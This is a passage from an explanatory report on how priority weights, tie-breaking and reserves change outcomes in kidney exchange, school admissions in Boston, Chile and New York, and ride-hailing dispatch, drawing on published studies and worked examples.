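Freedman and colleagues then made the weights nearly equal. They kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993. The match rates hardly changed, even though the top profile now counted for only 0.7 percent more than the bottom one, compared with about 360 times as much before.

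The narrow range of weights, from 0.993 to 1, made no difference because the tie-breaking run compares only solutions with the same number of patients, *Q*. Subtracting 0.993 from every weight lowers every solution's total by 0.993*Q*, which leaves their order unchanged. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 doesn't change the order either. These two steps turn the weights into the whole numbers from 0 to 7, so the program chooses the same solution with either set of weights.

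The spacing between weights can still matter. Suppose one pair can complete a three-way loop either with patients from the top and bottom profiles or with patients from the second and third. The first loop has the higher total under the survey scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced weights, 11 to 7.

This kind of conflict can't occur in an exchange that allows only two-way swaps. According to *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, a greedy procedure finds the best solution in such an exchange. It goes down the list of patients in order of weight and keeps each one who can still be matched alongside those already kept. Since it uses only the order, any two sets of weights with the same order give the same number of matched patients of each profile. Exchanges that allow longer loops lack this guarantee, but in the simulations the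 conflicts were evidently too rare to show up in the match rates.

Making such weights smaller therefore does not limit their effect, which depends on whether the patients are ranked at all.

### What happens to ties without a priority

Leaving ties alone does not treat patients equally either. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* compared three ways of choosing among solutions of maximum size, using test pools that each contained 200 pairs and 10 non-directed donors. The first method accepts whatever solution the solver returns, the second shuffles the order of the variables and constraints before each run, and the third draws a solution from a lottery. The lottery makes the lowest chance of being matched for any pair as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

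When the solver alone picked the solution, some pairs had almost no chance of a transplant, even though equally good solutions included them. The lottery gave them a one-in-five chance. It did not reduce the number of transplants, because every solution in the lottery had the maximum number. Shuffling did nearly as well and is much easier to program. Compared with shuffling, the lottery moved only a further 2.7 percent of the total coverage from the likelier pairs to the less likely ones.

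A lottery also lets fairness rules be stated in terms of each patient's chances. In *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, Zhang, Dai and Li (2025) consider legally or ethically protected characteristics such as race and gender. Women who have given birth are more likely to be highly sensitized, so women as a group are harder to match. Equalizing women's and men's overall match rates would mean matching extra highly sensitized women, which could put highly sensitized men at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues instead require similar match rates for women and men at each level of sensitization.

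In a very large random pool, a programme can provably favour one group over another with the same blood types and sensitization with almost no loss relative to the total. If the groups also have the same mix of blood types at each sensitization level, the upper bound on the relative loss from the whole rule is zero. This is because a large, dense pool contains so many interchangeable pairs that the programme can nearly always replace one with another. The proof assumes that any two pairs are compatible with the same fixed probability, so possible matches become more plentiful as the pool grows. Real pools have been smaller and sparser.

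### Strict priority in 73 American match runs

Dickerson and colleagues tested priorities that could reduce the number of transplants. They reran the first 73 match runs of the UNOS exchange, from October 2010 to August 2013. UNOS classifies patients as highly sensitized if tests suggest that their bodies would reject tissue from at least 80 percent of donors. Roughly 60 percent of the pool met this definition.

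Under the strictest rule, the program had to match as many highly sensitized patients as possible and only then maximize the total. This amounts to giving those patients a bonus of unlimited size. The losses below do not account for matches that later fail.

| Loss in a match run | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the UNOS objective | 2.76% | 19.04% |
| Share of transplants | 4.09% | 33.33% |
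| Number of transplants | 0.55 | 4 |

About half of the 73 runs lost no transplants, and the average loss over all of them was 0.55, so the runs that did lose transplants lost about one each. That is a small loss for an unlimited priority, although a policymaker might still object to a rule that can lose a third of the transplants in a bad run.

These numbers count planned transplants, and most planned transplants never happen. A patient may fall ill, or a final blood test may reveal an incompatibility. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a program that maximized the expected number of transplants. In one version, every match had a 70 percent chance of failing. In another, a quarter of the matches had failure rates of 0 to 20 percent, and the rest had rates of 80 to 100 percent. Roughly half of the runs again lost nothing. But with the uneven failure rates, some runs lost nearly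 all of their expected transplants, because the rule forced the program to give sensitized patients matches that were almost certain to fail.

The theory in the same paper is much more reassuring than these results. Dickerson and colleagues prove that strict priority reduces total transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6 percent, in very large random pools without chains. With American blood-type frequencies, the limit is about 1.5 percent.

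In the proof, the loss comes from a single group, highly sensitized type O patients whose donors have type AB. The program can match all other sensitized patients with almost no loss. To include one from this group, it has to give up one transplant, for example by replacing a three-way loop with a two-way loop. This happens in the four-pair pool, where Z's patient has type O and Z's donor has type AB. Type AB is rare, so this group is small.

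In simulated pools of 10 to 500 pairs, average losses under strict priority were about 2 percent or less. Losses in real pools were higher and more erratic for two reasons. Real pools had fewer possible matches than in the random model, so a displaced patient was less likely to find another match. Also, an average run matched only about ten patients, so one lost transplant was about a tenth of the total.

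Dickerson and colleagues also tested the weighted rule, raising the bonus from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.05. They plotted the average number of patients matched against the average number of sensitized patients matched. In the chart without failures, the labelled points are at bonuses of 0, 0.05, 0.7, 2.05 and 3, so even the smallest nonzero bonus changed the outcome.

This first step probably sacrificed few transplants. If all transplants count equally, a bonus of 0.05 justifies losing one only if at least twenty more sensitized patients are matched, about twice as many people as an average run matched in total. The bonus must mostly have broken ties in favour of sensitized patients. UNOS points differ between patients, so some of these may have been near-ties, where favouring sensitized patients slightly lowered the point total. The label at 2.05 also fits the arithmetic, because 2.05 is the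 first step above 2, and above 2 the program will give up two transplants to match one more sensitized patient.

Even the largest bonuses had modest effects on average. Across the whole chart, transplants per run range from roughly 9.3 to 9.9, and those for sensitized patients range from roughly 2.9 to 3.8. With the uneven failure rates, the first label after zero is 0.25. This may be because expected values rarely tie exactly when each match has its own chance of failing, although the labels may mark only some of the points.

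### How small was the "small" weight?

McElfresh and Dickerson give the strongest warnings about weights in kidney exchange. They prove that strict priority can reduce the number of transplants by up to (*L* − 2)/*L* when loops can contain up to *L* pairs, and by up to (*R* − 1)/*R* when chains can include up to *R* patients. The worst-case loss is one third with loops of three and 95 percent with chains of 20.

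They prove the same limits for a weighted rule, but only for large weights. The example with the chain of 20 patients needed a bonus of 19, so these theorems don't show that a small weight can do great damage.

Non-directed donors can also reduce the loss caused by giving some patients priority. McElfresh and Dickerson prove that, in the large random pools of the earlier theory, adding such donors never raises the limit of 2/33 on this loss. The loss from strict priority falls to zero once there is more than one non-directed donor for every eight pairs.

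They then reran 314 UNOS exchanges from 2010 to 2016 and reported the worst loss for each rule. They allowed loops of up to three pairs, tried several limits on chain length, and varied each match's chance of success from 10 to 100 percent. They reported that even small weights allowed large losses in some exchanges, and that the problem grew as matches became less likely to succeed.

These high losses are not strong evidence that small edits are dangerous, because they almost certainly come from a weight of 2. The caption of the main chart gives the weight as 0.1, which is almost certainly a mistake. The procedure lists weights of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20, and the appendix gives 2 as the smallest weight tested. A bonus of 2 makes one sensitized patient count as much as three ordinary ones. By the *b*/(1 + *b*) bound, a bonus of 0.1 can't reduce the expected transplants in any exchange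 by more than 9.1 percent, while a bonus of 2 can reduce them by up to 67 percent.

A small example shows why giving some patients priority reduces expected transplants more when matches are unreliable. A loop goes ahead only if every match in it succeeds. If each match succeeds with probability *p*, a loop of *k* patients yields *kp*^k expected transplants. Suppose a two-way loop of ordinary patients shares a pair with a three-way loop that includes one sensitized patient, who receives a bonus weight of *b*. The two-way loop is worth 2*p*² and the three-way loop is worth (3 + *b*)*p*³, so the program picks the three-way loop when *p* is above 2/(3 + *b*).

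| Bonus for the sensitized patient | Three-way loop wins when *p* is above | Largest possible loss of expected transplants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.645 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Unlimited (strict priority) | 0 | nearly 100% |

The bonus of 0.1 changes the decision only when *p* is between 0.645 and 0.667, where the two loops are almost equally good. The bonus of 2 changes it over a wide range, including cases where the three-way loop is a poor choice. In the tests, when matches had at most an 80 percent chance of success, the bonus of 2 was enough to produce the worst loss found at any weight. With more reliable matches, the worst losses were often below 30 percent.

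### A rule with a limit on the loss

McElfresh and Dickerson also propose a hybrid rule that favours sensitized patients until the cost becomes too high. Let *H* be the total weight of transplants to sensitized patients and *O* the total for everyone else. A policymaker picks a threshold Δ, and the program gives each solution a score:

- 2*H* if *H* and *O* differ by at most Δ
- *O* + *H* − Δ if *O* is larger by more than Δ
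- *O* + *H* + Δ if *H* is larger by more than Δ.

If several solutions that meet the first condition tie for the best score, the program picks the one that does most for the other patients.

Suppose Δ is 2, and the largest solution serves seven ordinary and three sensitized patients. Its score is 10 − 2 = 8. A solution with four ordinary and five sensitized patients scores 2 × 5 = 10, so the exchange chooses it over the largest solution, giving up one transplant to help two more sensitized patients. A solution with one ordinary and four sensitized patients scores only 5 + 2 = 7, so the exchange would not give up five transplants to help one more sensitized patient.

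The limit on the loss follows from the three formulas. A solution's score differs from its plain total, *O* + *H*, by at most Δ, so the solution with the best score can fall short of the best total by at most 2Δ. If Δ is a tenth of the best total, the price of fairness can't exceed 20 percent.

In the 314 exchanges, the rule stayed within this limit, but at low success rates its worst result for sensitized patients was no transplants. Another rule always gave them at least a tenth of the best they could get, but its worst-case loss of total transplants rose steadily as matches became less reliable. Where these goals conflict, a policymaker has to choose between guaranteeing the group a minimum and limiting the total loss.

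Another weakness of the hybrid rule is that it does nothing for sensitized patients in the pools where they are furthest behind. If *O* exceeds *H* by more than Δ in every available solution, the program subtracts the same Δ from every solution's score and therefore picks the one with the largest total.

### Priorities over months and years

All the results on real match runs cover each run in isolation, but exchanges run repeatedly, and anyone left out of one run may return in the next. In the single-driver example, a bonus for hospital patients reduced the number of them served over a whole day. In the five-year simulations by Freedman and colleagues, by contrast, the favoured profiles gained and the overall match rate stayed the same. The researchers note that the stable rate was not guaranteed, because the patients matched today affect who is available tomorrow.

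Real programmes also change a patient's weight over time, for example by adding points for waiting. Freedman and colleagues cite a proposal to revise the UNOS points to reflect how sensitized a patient is and whether the patient's donor gave a kidney in an exchange but the patient never received one. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* tests a weighting formula from the 2025 policies of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the American national transplant system.

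The test treated the 25 pools as monthly batches of new arrivals and ran them in 30 different orders. Each month the program matched the pairs it could and carried the rest over. With only two-way swaps allowed, each of the three ways of breaking ties matched about 1,243 pairs in total. Waiting times among those matched differed a little, as the table shows in 30-day months.

| How the program broke ties | Average wait | Wait at the 90th percentile |
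|---|---|---|
| Left to the solver | 3.71 | 11.10 |
| Shuffled | 3.53 | 10.43 |
| Lottery | 3.52 | 10.43 |

Shuffling shortened the average wait by about five days and the 90th-percentile wait by about twenty. Each shuffle mixes patients left over from earlier months with new arrivals, so the solver is less likely to keep passing over the same people. The difference also suggests that ties, or near-ties too close for the solver to separate, remain common under a real points system. If the points had always determined a single best solution, tie-breaking could not have affected anyone's wait.

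Allowing three-way loops had a much larger effect than any tie-breaking method. The number of matched pairs rose to about 1,531, and the average wait fell to 2.94 months even with the solver's default choice among tied solutions. Test pools built from summary statistics rather than patient records had unrealistically many possible matches, and in those pools the choice of tie-breaking method changed the average wait by less than a day.

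Priorities also conflict when matching is run repeatedly. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (Gao, 2019) compares a rule that always favours highly sensitized patients with one that always favours patients in urgent need, whose kidneys have almost stopped working. A sensitized patient in stable health can wait for the next run, but an urgent patient may not survive until then. Using American figures, Gao estimates that after ten rounds the urgency rule would lose about 9 percent fewer patients than the sensitization rule.

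That figure is only a rough guide. Gao derives an upper limit on deaths under each rule and subtracts one from the other, but this doesn't limit the true difference. The model also leaves out chains and assumes that 35 percent of unmatched urgent patients and 25 percent of other unmatched patients die or drop out in each round. Gao acknowledges that data on these rates are limited. The basic conflict doesn't depend on the exact rates, though, because a kidney given to a sensitized patient today may be one that an urgent patient needed before the next run.

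## What did priorities and reserves do in school choice?

Deferred acceptance doesn't maximize any total, so the loss bounds for exact optimizers don't apply to school priorities and reserves. The effect of changing a priority or reserve depends on which students schools reject as a result and where those students apply next.

Researchers can still measure the effect as they do in kidney exchange, by rerunning past years with one rule changed and counting the students who end up at a different school. Some of the largest effects come from the precedence order, which is the order in which a school fills its different types of places. Officials have often treated it as a technical detail.

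### How a school fills two kinds of places

When schools have several types of places, deferred acceptance changes only in how each school decides which applicants to hold. The school fills its places in precedence order, giving each one to the applicant with the highest priority for that type of place among those it has not yet placed. When students rejected elsewhere apply, the school fills all its places again from the start, choosing among the new applicants and the students it was holding.

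A child who qualifies for a reserved place also competes for the open ones. The precedence order determines which type of place that child takes, and therefore which places remain for other children.

*The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this matters with the example of a school that has 100 places, half of them reserved for children who live nearby, in its walk zone. The applicants are 100 walk-zone children and 100 others, and each child has one random lottery number.

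If the school fills the reserved places first, the 50 walk-zone children with the best lottery numbers take them. The other 50 then compete for the open places with 100 outsiders, about half of whom have better numbers than any of the remaining walk-zone children. Nearly all the open places therefore go to outsiders, and the school ends up with about 50 children from each group, just as it would in a plain lottery with no reserve.

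If the school fills the open places first, the children with the 50 best numbers get them, about 25 from each group. The reserved places then go to 50 of the 75 remaining walk-zone children. The school ends up with 75 walk-zone children and 25 others.

| Rule | Walk-zone children admitted (approximate) |
|---|---|
| No reserve | 50 |
| Half reserved, reserved places first | 50 |
| Half reserved, with the open places filled in the middle | 63 |
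| Half reserved, open places first | 75 |
| All places reserved | 100 |

When a school fills its reserve first and uses a single lottery, the reserve only sets a minimum. If the lottery alone would have admitted fewer than 50 walk-zone children, the reserve raises the number to 50, and otherwise it changes nothing. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) calls this a "minimum guarantee" and calls a reserve that the school fills last "over-and-above".

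Dur and colleagues trace the disadvantage to two causes. When the school fills the open places, fewer walk-zone children are left, and they have the worst lottery numbers. A fresh lottery for the open places would remove the second cause. Walk-zone children would then win about a third of the open places, for a total of about 67 places.

### Boston's walk zones

In 1999 Boston stopped using race to assign pupils, and many residents wanted to go back to neighbourhood schools. As a compromise, the School Committee gave walk-zone children priority for half the places at a school, rather than all of them as before.

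Dur and colleagues tested this compromise on the applications from 2009 to 2012, changing only the rules and keeping each family's list and lottery number the same. Keeping the lists fixed is reasonable because deferred acceptance gives families no reason to misreport their preferences when they can list as many schools as they want.

| Entry grade | Applicants | Assigned differently with no walk-zone priority | Assigned differently with priority at every place |
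|---|---|---|---|
| K1 (age four) | 8,333 | 252 (3%) | 1,619 (19%) |
| K2 (age five) | 7,739 | 281 (4%) | 1,308 (17%) |
| 6 | 8,786 | 123 (1%) | 848 (10%) |

A priority at half of all places changed the assignment of about one K1 applicant in 33. The right-hand column shows that priority at every place would have changed the assignment of one in five, so the small effect wasn't because families were indifferent or because everybody got a nearby school anyway.

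Boston's system was close to filling the walk-zone places first, differing slightly for children with an older sibling at a school outside their walk zone. The reserve therefore worked much like a guaranteed minimum of half the places. In most cases that minimum was too low to matter, because even with no priority at all, 61 percent of the K1 children who got a place would have been in a walk-zone school.

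The next table shows the share of all K1 applicants who would have got a walk-zone school under each rule. About a quarter of applicants got no school on their list under any of these rules.

| Rule | K1 applicants in a walk-zone school |
|---|---|
| No priority | 46.2% |
| Half the places, walk-zone places first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% |
| Half the places, alternating between types | 49.0% |
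| Half the places, open places in the middle | 50.7% |
| Half the places, open places first | 54.8% |
| Priority at every place | 57.4% |

Filling open places first instead of walk-zone places first raises the share by 8.2 percentage points, or 73 percent of the full range between no priority and priority everywhere, even though the number of walk-zone places stays the same. Compared with Boston's actual system, filling open places first would have put 640 more K1 children in walk-zone schools over the four years. Dur and colleagues also calculated that a district that filled its open places first could have matched the actual results of Boston's nominal 50 percent with walk-zone priority at only 5 to 10 percent of places. In the journal version, *Reserve Design* (2018), Dur, Kominers and colleagues conclude that changing the precedence order has an effect comparable to changing the size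 of the reserve.

These rules barely affected how highly families had ranked the schools their children got. Between 43 and 44 percent of K1 applicants got their first choice whether the priority covered none of the places, half of them (whichever half was filled first), or all of them. The rules mainly changed which children got the places they wanted.

Extending walk-zone priority to every place would have put 857 more K1 children in walk-zone schools and reassigned 1,619 children, or about 1.9 for each extra walk-zone child. In a full school, a child who gains a place takes it from another child, so a ratio near two suggests that most of the changes stayed close to the disputed places.

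### How Boston came to drop the priority

In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino called for a system that would send more children to schools near home. This puzzled people, because children from the neighbourhood already had priority for half of every school's places. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, who co-wrote the Boston research, took their results to the school department and the mayor's advisory committee.

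The department first proposed putting the open places in the middle, which would have moved K1 outcomes about halfway between those of the two extreme orders. Advocates of wider choice objected. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional planning agency, argued that any further advantage for walk-zone children would most hurt Black and Hispanic students, who depended more on schools outside their walk zones. The city was also about to adopt a plan that gave each family fewer schools to choose from.

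In February 2013 the advisory committee recommended keeping the existing order until someone could study it further. Pathak and Sönmez then testified that the city had been misleading parents by accident and would be doing so deliberately if it kept the rule. Superintendent Carol Johnson agreed. In March she told the School Committee that the priority "does not in fact actually help students attend schools closer to home", and the committee abolished it for elementary and middle schools.

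Much of this history comes from Sönmez, who took part in it and had a view about who was behaving well. But the numbers support Johnson's reasoning. Dropping the priority was close to what the city was already doing, while filling the open places first would have changed far more.

Reserve policies are easy to misunderstand, and Boston's officials were not unusually careless. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) asked 1,013 members of an American survey panel to choose between reserve policies. Misunderstanding was widespread and led people to support policies that served their own interests poorly.

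### Eight students and four schools

In Boston, every step that strengthened the walk-zone priority increased the number of children assigned to schools in their walk zone, but Dur and colleagues give an example in which strengthening the priority reduces that number.

Schools A, B, C and D have two places each. At every school, one place gives priority to walk-zone students and the other is open. The school fills the walk-zone place first. A lottery ranks the students within each group and decides who gets the open places.

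| Student | Walk zone | Lottery rank | Preferences | School before | School after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | A, B, C, D | A | A |
| 2 | A | 8 | A, B, C, D | D | A |
| 3 | B | 3 | B, A, C, D | B | B |
| 4 | B | 4 | B, A, C, D | B | C |
| 5 | C | 5 | C, A, B, D | C | C |
| 6 | C | 6 | C, A, B, D | C | D |
| 7 | D | 7 | D, A, B, C | D | D |
| 8 | D | 2 | A, B, C, D | A | B |

In the first run, students 1, 2 and 8 apply to A. Student 1 gets the walk-zone place, and student 8 gets the open place ahead of student 2. Student 2, who has the worst lottery number, also fails to get into B or C and takes a free place at D. The six students other than 2 and 8 are all at their walk-zone schools.

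Now the district turns A's open place into a second walk-zone place. School A keeps students 1 and 2 and rejects student 8, which starts a rejection chain:

- Student 8 applies to B and takes the open place from student 4.
- Student 4 fails to get into A, applies to C and takes the open place from student 6.
- Student 6 fails to get into A or B, and takes the free place at D that student 2 no longer needs.

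Changing the type of one place moves four of the eight students to a different school. Student 2 goes from a last choice to a first choice, while students 8, 4 and 6 drop from their first choices to their second, third and fourth, respectively. The number of students at their walk-zone school falls from six to five, because A gains one and B and C each lose one. The result is the same if the district keeps the place types unchanged and has A fill its open place first.

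School A's own count went up, and Dur and colleagues prove that neither edit can reduce the number of walk-zone students at the school where the district makes it. Given the same applicants, the edited school picks every walk-zone student it would have picked before, and possibly more. The proof also shows that applicants who arrive later through rejection chains can't reverse the gain. In an exact optimizer, raising a weight can never reduce the total of what it favours, but here the guarantee covers only the edited school and not the citywide total.

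A reserve can also increase the number of minority students at a school while leaving minority students worse off. Che and colleagues describe a case with three schools, A, B and C, each with one place and each ranking student 1 first, student 2 second and student 3 third. Students 2 and 3 belong to a minority. Student 1's order of preference is A, C, B, student 2's is C, A, B, and student 3's is A, B, C. With no reserve, students 1 and 2 get their first choices and student 3 goes to B. If A reserves its place for the minority, student 3 displaces student 1 there, student 1 displaces student 2 at C, and student 2 displaces student 3 at A, so student 3 still ends up at B. School A has gained a minority student, but students 1 and 2 have dropped to their second choices and nobody is better off.

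Such cases seem to be exceptions. In simulations that Che and colleagues summarize, reserves made minority students better off on average, and up to 30 percent of them gained.

### How far a rejection chain runs

A chain stops when a rejected student finds a free place or runs out of schools to try. Its length therefore depends on how many schools have room and whether rejected students tend to apply to them.

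*Signal to noise in matching markets* (2016) calculates the average length of a rejection chain in a random market, where each rejected student's next choice is equally likely to be any university. If a fraction *f* of universities has room, each application ends the chain with probability *f*, so a chain takes 1/*f* applications on average. If one university in ten has room, the average is ten applications, regardless of the number of students. The paper also proves that, under its conditions, the share of students affected by all the chains together approaches zero as the market grows.

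Real families tend to agree on which schools are good rather than choosing at random. *Post-Match Error Mitigation for Deferred Acceptance* (Gale, Marian and Pennock, 2024) describes the case of full agreement, where all students rank the schools identically and all schools rank the students identically. A student who loses a place at the top school then displaces someone at the second, who displaces someone at the third, and so on down to the schools with free places, which makes the chain as long as the list of schools.

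Gale and colleagues also simulated an intermediate case, with 900 students, ten schools of 100 places each, and preferences that were half shared and half individual. One of the errors they studied amounts to an unannounced priority, because the most popular school moves some randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise have rejected to the top of its list. When it moved up ten students, ten others lost their places there and about five more lost places further along the chains. The number of indirect losers grew roughly in proportion to the number of students moved up, so about one and a half students lost a place they preferred for each one favoured. There were 100 more places than students, which helped to keep chains short.

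When a school wrongly favours some applicants, many more people may feel wronged than lose a place. Gale and colleagues calculate that if the school favours *N* random applicants, about *N*/(*N* + 1) of the other rejected applicants rank above at least one of them. With four favoured applicants, that is 80 percent.

Chains that return to the school where they began, as in the three-student case, can also make predictions about precedence wrong. Noda and Yago (2026), in *The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria Admissions*, study colleges that fill some places by one criterion and the rest by another, such as exam results and sporting ability. For a fixed set of applicants, each criterion has more influence on the whole class when the college applies it second because, as in Boston, students who are strong on both criteria use up places of the first type. Under deferred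 acceptance, this result can fail only if switching the order starts a chain that comes back and changes who applies to the college. Under certain regularity conditions, the share of colleges where this happens approaches zero as the market grows. However, if a college applies a third criterion after the two that switch, the result can fail even without a chain.

Officials in Japan face this choice now. Public high schools in Hokkaido fill about 70 percent of their places by weighing exam scores and school records equally. They then fill two blocks of about 15 percent each, one emphasizing records and the other exams, and each school chooses which block to fill first. From 2028, schools in Osaka may fill up to half their places in the first stage by criteria that reflect their own educational mission. Noda and Yago's result implies that, all else equal, applying a criterion earlier can only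 weaken its effect, even though it sounds natural to put the most important criterion first. They don't judge the Osaka reform as a whole, because it changes several other things too.

### Chile's two reserves

The most extensive test comes from Chile's national admission system. Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026), in *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, rebuilt nine years of assignments, from 2017 to 2025, and reproduced all 3,795,168 published results exactly. (A student who applied in two years counts twice.)

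Some Chilean schools have one reserve for disadvantaged students and another for high academic achievers. About 35 percent of the eligible applicants to these schools qualify for both. The law sets the eligibility and ranking rules for each reserve, but it doesn't specify which reserve the system should consider a student for first.

The order of the reserves matters because a student who qualifies for both reserves can block someone who qualifies for only one. Suppose a school has one place in each reserve. Student X qualifies for both, and student Y, who ranks lower, is disadvantaged but not a high achiever. If X takes the disadvantaged place, Y can't use the academic one, and it goes to someone who doesn't qualify for it. If X takes the academic place, Y gets the disadvantaged one, and both places go to students who qualify for them. If Y were a high achiever who was not disadvantaged,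 X would have to take the disadvantaged place to get the same result.

Chile's system considers most students for the academic reserve first. Doğan and colleagues examined all 127 cases in which a programme, meaning one grade at one school, had both reserves in a given year. They counted a failure wherever a different arrangement would have put more eligible students in reserved places without removing anyone whose admission the rules protect.

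| | Actual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Programme-cycles that underused their reserves | 25 | 104 |
| Reserved places that eligible students could have filled but did not | 285 | 962 |
| Of these, places at programmes where no rejected student had a claim | 264 | 371 |

Reversing an order that the law leaves open would therefore have made failures about four times as common. However, the number of missing places overstates the harm to students, as the last row shows. Under the actual order, 264 of the 285 missing places were at programmes that had already admitted enough eligible students but recorded them in the wrong type of place, so admitting a rejected student would not have helped. Under the reversed order, up to 591 of the missing places would have affected who got in.

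Doğan and colleagues also designed a replacement procedure. Before committing a student to a reserved place, it checks that eligible students can still fill as many of the remaining reserved places as possible. It removes every failure under either order. With the academic reserve first, it fills 281 more reserved places with eligible students than the actual system does, but sends only 89 of the 3.8 million applicants to a different programme.

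Their procedure also isolates the effect of the order, because both versions use the reserves fully. Switching from academic first to disadvantaged first gives 1,185 applicants a different programme. That is about 2 percent of the 55,857 applicants who listed a school with both reserves, or roughly nine students for each of the 127 programme-cycles. It is only 0.03 percent of all applicants, because most never listed such a school.

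Overall, 591 of the affected students preferred their assignment with the academic reserve first and 594 preferred the other, but preferences differed by eligibility.

| Reserve the student qualified for | Affected | Better off with academic first | Better off with disadvantaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged only | 304 | 247 | 57 |
| Academic only | 332 | 60 | 272 |
| Both | 388 | 205 | 183 |
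| Neither | 161 | 79 | 82 |

Students who qualify for only one reserve usually do better when the other reserve is filled first, because students who qualify for both then take places from that other reserve. An official who put the disadvantaged reserve first to show support would have harmed about four in five of the affected students who qualified for that reserve alone.

The bottom row is the clearest measurement of rejection chains in a real system. These 161 students qualified for neither reserve, so the order could affect them only through other students' rejections. They make up 14 percent of all affected students. Chains probably affected some of the others too, so 14 percent is the minimum share affected by chains.

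### New York's second round

New York City reserves places for disadvantaged students at its specialized high schools, which otherwise admit students only by an entrance exam. Under its Discovery Program, the city first runs deferred acceptance for the general places. It then runs it again for the reserved places, considering only disadvantaged students who didn't get a general place. Students admitted to reserved places must attend a three-week summer course.

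The separate rounds can penalize high scorers. Suppose school P has two places, school Q has one, and everyone prefers P. An advantaged student has the top score, followed by two disadvantaged students, T and then U. Without a reserve, the top scorer and T go to P, and U goes to Q. If P reserves one place for the second round, the top scorer takes its only general place and T goes to Q. U is left unplaced in the first round and gets P's reserved place in the second, which T would have got by scoring below U.

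Faenza, Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Discovering Opportunities in New York City's Discovery Program*, looked for this pattern in admissions data from 2005–06 to 2016–17. They found about 950 cases a year in which a disadvantaged student would have preferred a school that had admitted a lower-scoring disadvantaged student. These cases involved about 650 students a year, at schools that together admit around 5,000. Compared with no reserve, roughly the top 500 disadvantaged students got schools they liked less, while those ranked from about 500 to 2,200 got schools they liked more.

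These counts assume that students care which school they attend and don't mind the summer course. Faenza and colleagues think this is reasonable for most students, but the city doesn't ask students about it. A student who would give up a preferred school to avoid the course has lost nothing.

Faenza and colleagues also compared two ways of filling both types of places in a single run. With the same number of reserved places, New York's two rounds admitted the most disadvantaged students, and a single run that filled reserved places first admitted the fewest, as Boston's experience would suggest. They recommend a single run that fills the general places first. In the example, T would then take P's reserved place and U would go to Q. The city could keep its exam, its software and the forms families fill in. If the change reduced the number of disadvantaged students admitted, the city could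 reserve more places.

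## What do fairness terms do in ride-hailing?

A ride-hailing company solves a new matching problem every few seconds, whereas a school district assigns places once a year. The same drivers return all day, each time in a new place and with different earnings. A term that favours low earners therefore changes where drivers are and what they have earned before the next match. Its effect over a week can differ from its effect on one match. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from simulations.

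### How a platform scores a pairing

Under batch dispatch, a company collects the open requests and idle drivers over a short window and matches them all together, instead of sending the nearest car to each request as it arrives. DiDi, a Chinese company that matches tens of millions of requests a day according to *Ride-Hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, has published its method in some detail. In the version described by Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, the program solves a matching every two seconds with an exact algorithm. The edge between a driver and a rider has the weight

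*p* × (*a* × fare + *b* × future value − *c* × pickup penalty).

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the trip will go ahead. The future value is the change in the driver's expected later earnings from moving from the present location to the rider's destination. The penalty grows with the distance to the pickup. The program rescales all three quantities to a range from 0 to 1, so *a*, *b* and *c* set their relative importance. An automated search chose these weights by trying many settings in a simulator, and the results differed greatly between two cities.

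| | Fare (*a*) | Future value (*b*) | Pickup penalty (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City I, start of day | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.002 |
| City I, end of day | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.004 |
| City II, start of day | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| City II, end of day | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.550 |

The program gives the fare less weight as the day goes on because it learns future values from that day's trips, and its early estimates are poor. This shift can change a driver's assignment. Suppose a driver in City II could take either of two riders who are equally close and equally likely to complete the trip. The trip to a suburb has a rescaled fare of 0.9 and a future value of 0.3, while the trip to the centre has a fare of 0.4 and a future value of 0.7. Before the pickup penalty, which is the same for both, the suburban trip scores higher in the morning (0.76 to 0.47), and the central trip scores higher at night (0.64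 to 0.41).

The table also shows why the effect of a fairness weight depends on the other weights. Pickup distance counts over a hundred times as much in City II as in City I. A fairness term with a weight of 0.1, on the same scale of 0 to 1, would far outweigh pickup distance in City I but count less than half as much in City II.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its decisions, supplies only the future values in this system. The matching is still an ordinary assignment problem, so the loss bounds for exact optimizers apply to each batch, but not to the whole day.

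DiDi tested a limited version in five cities for two weeks, switching every three hours between the new method and one that ignored the future. The change in total driver income ranged from −0.7 to +2.0 percent, depending on the city. The company judges dispatch by total driver income and by the shares of requests that drivers accept and complete, all of which can improve while some drivers earn less.

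DiDi has since begun to replace the formula. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model that takes a whole batch as input and selects pairs one at a time. In live tests in three cities, it raised the completion rate by 3.9 percent and driver income by 3.0 percent compared with the existing system. The model has no table of edge weights for a policymaker to edit, so a fairness goal would have to be added through training, and the guarantees for exact optimizers would not cover the result.

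### Two drivers and two riders

Driver A is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 4 minutes from rider 2. Driver B is 4 minutes from rider 1 and 3 minutes from rider 2. Rider 1 pays 20 and rider 2 pays 8. The company normally minimizes total waiting time, but B has earned less that day, so the company now treats each unit of fare that goes to B as worth *w* minutes of waiting.

| Assignment | Total wait | B's fare | Score to minimize |
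|---|---|---|---|
| A takes rider 1, B takes rider 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 8 | 5 − 8*w* |
| A takes rider 2, B takes rider 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 20 | 8 − 20*w* |

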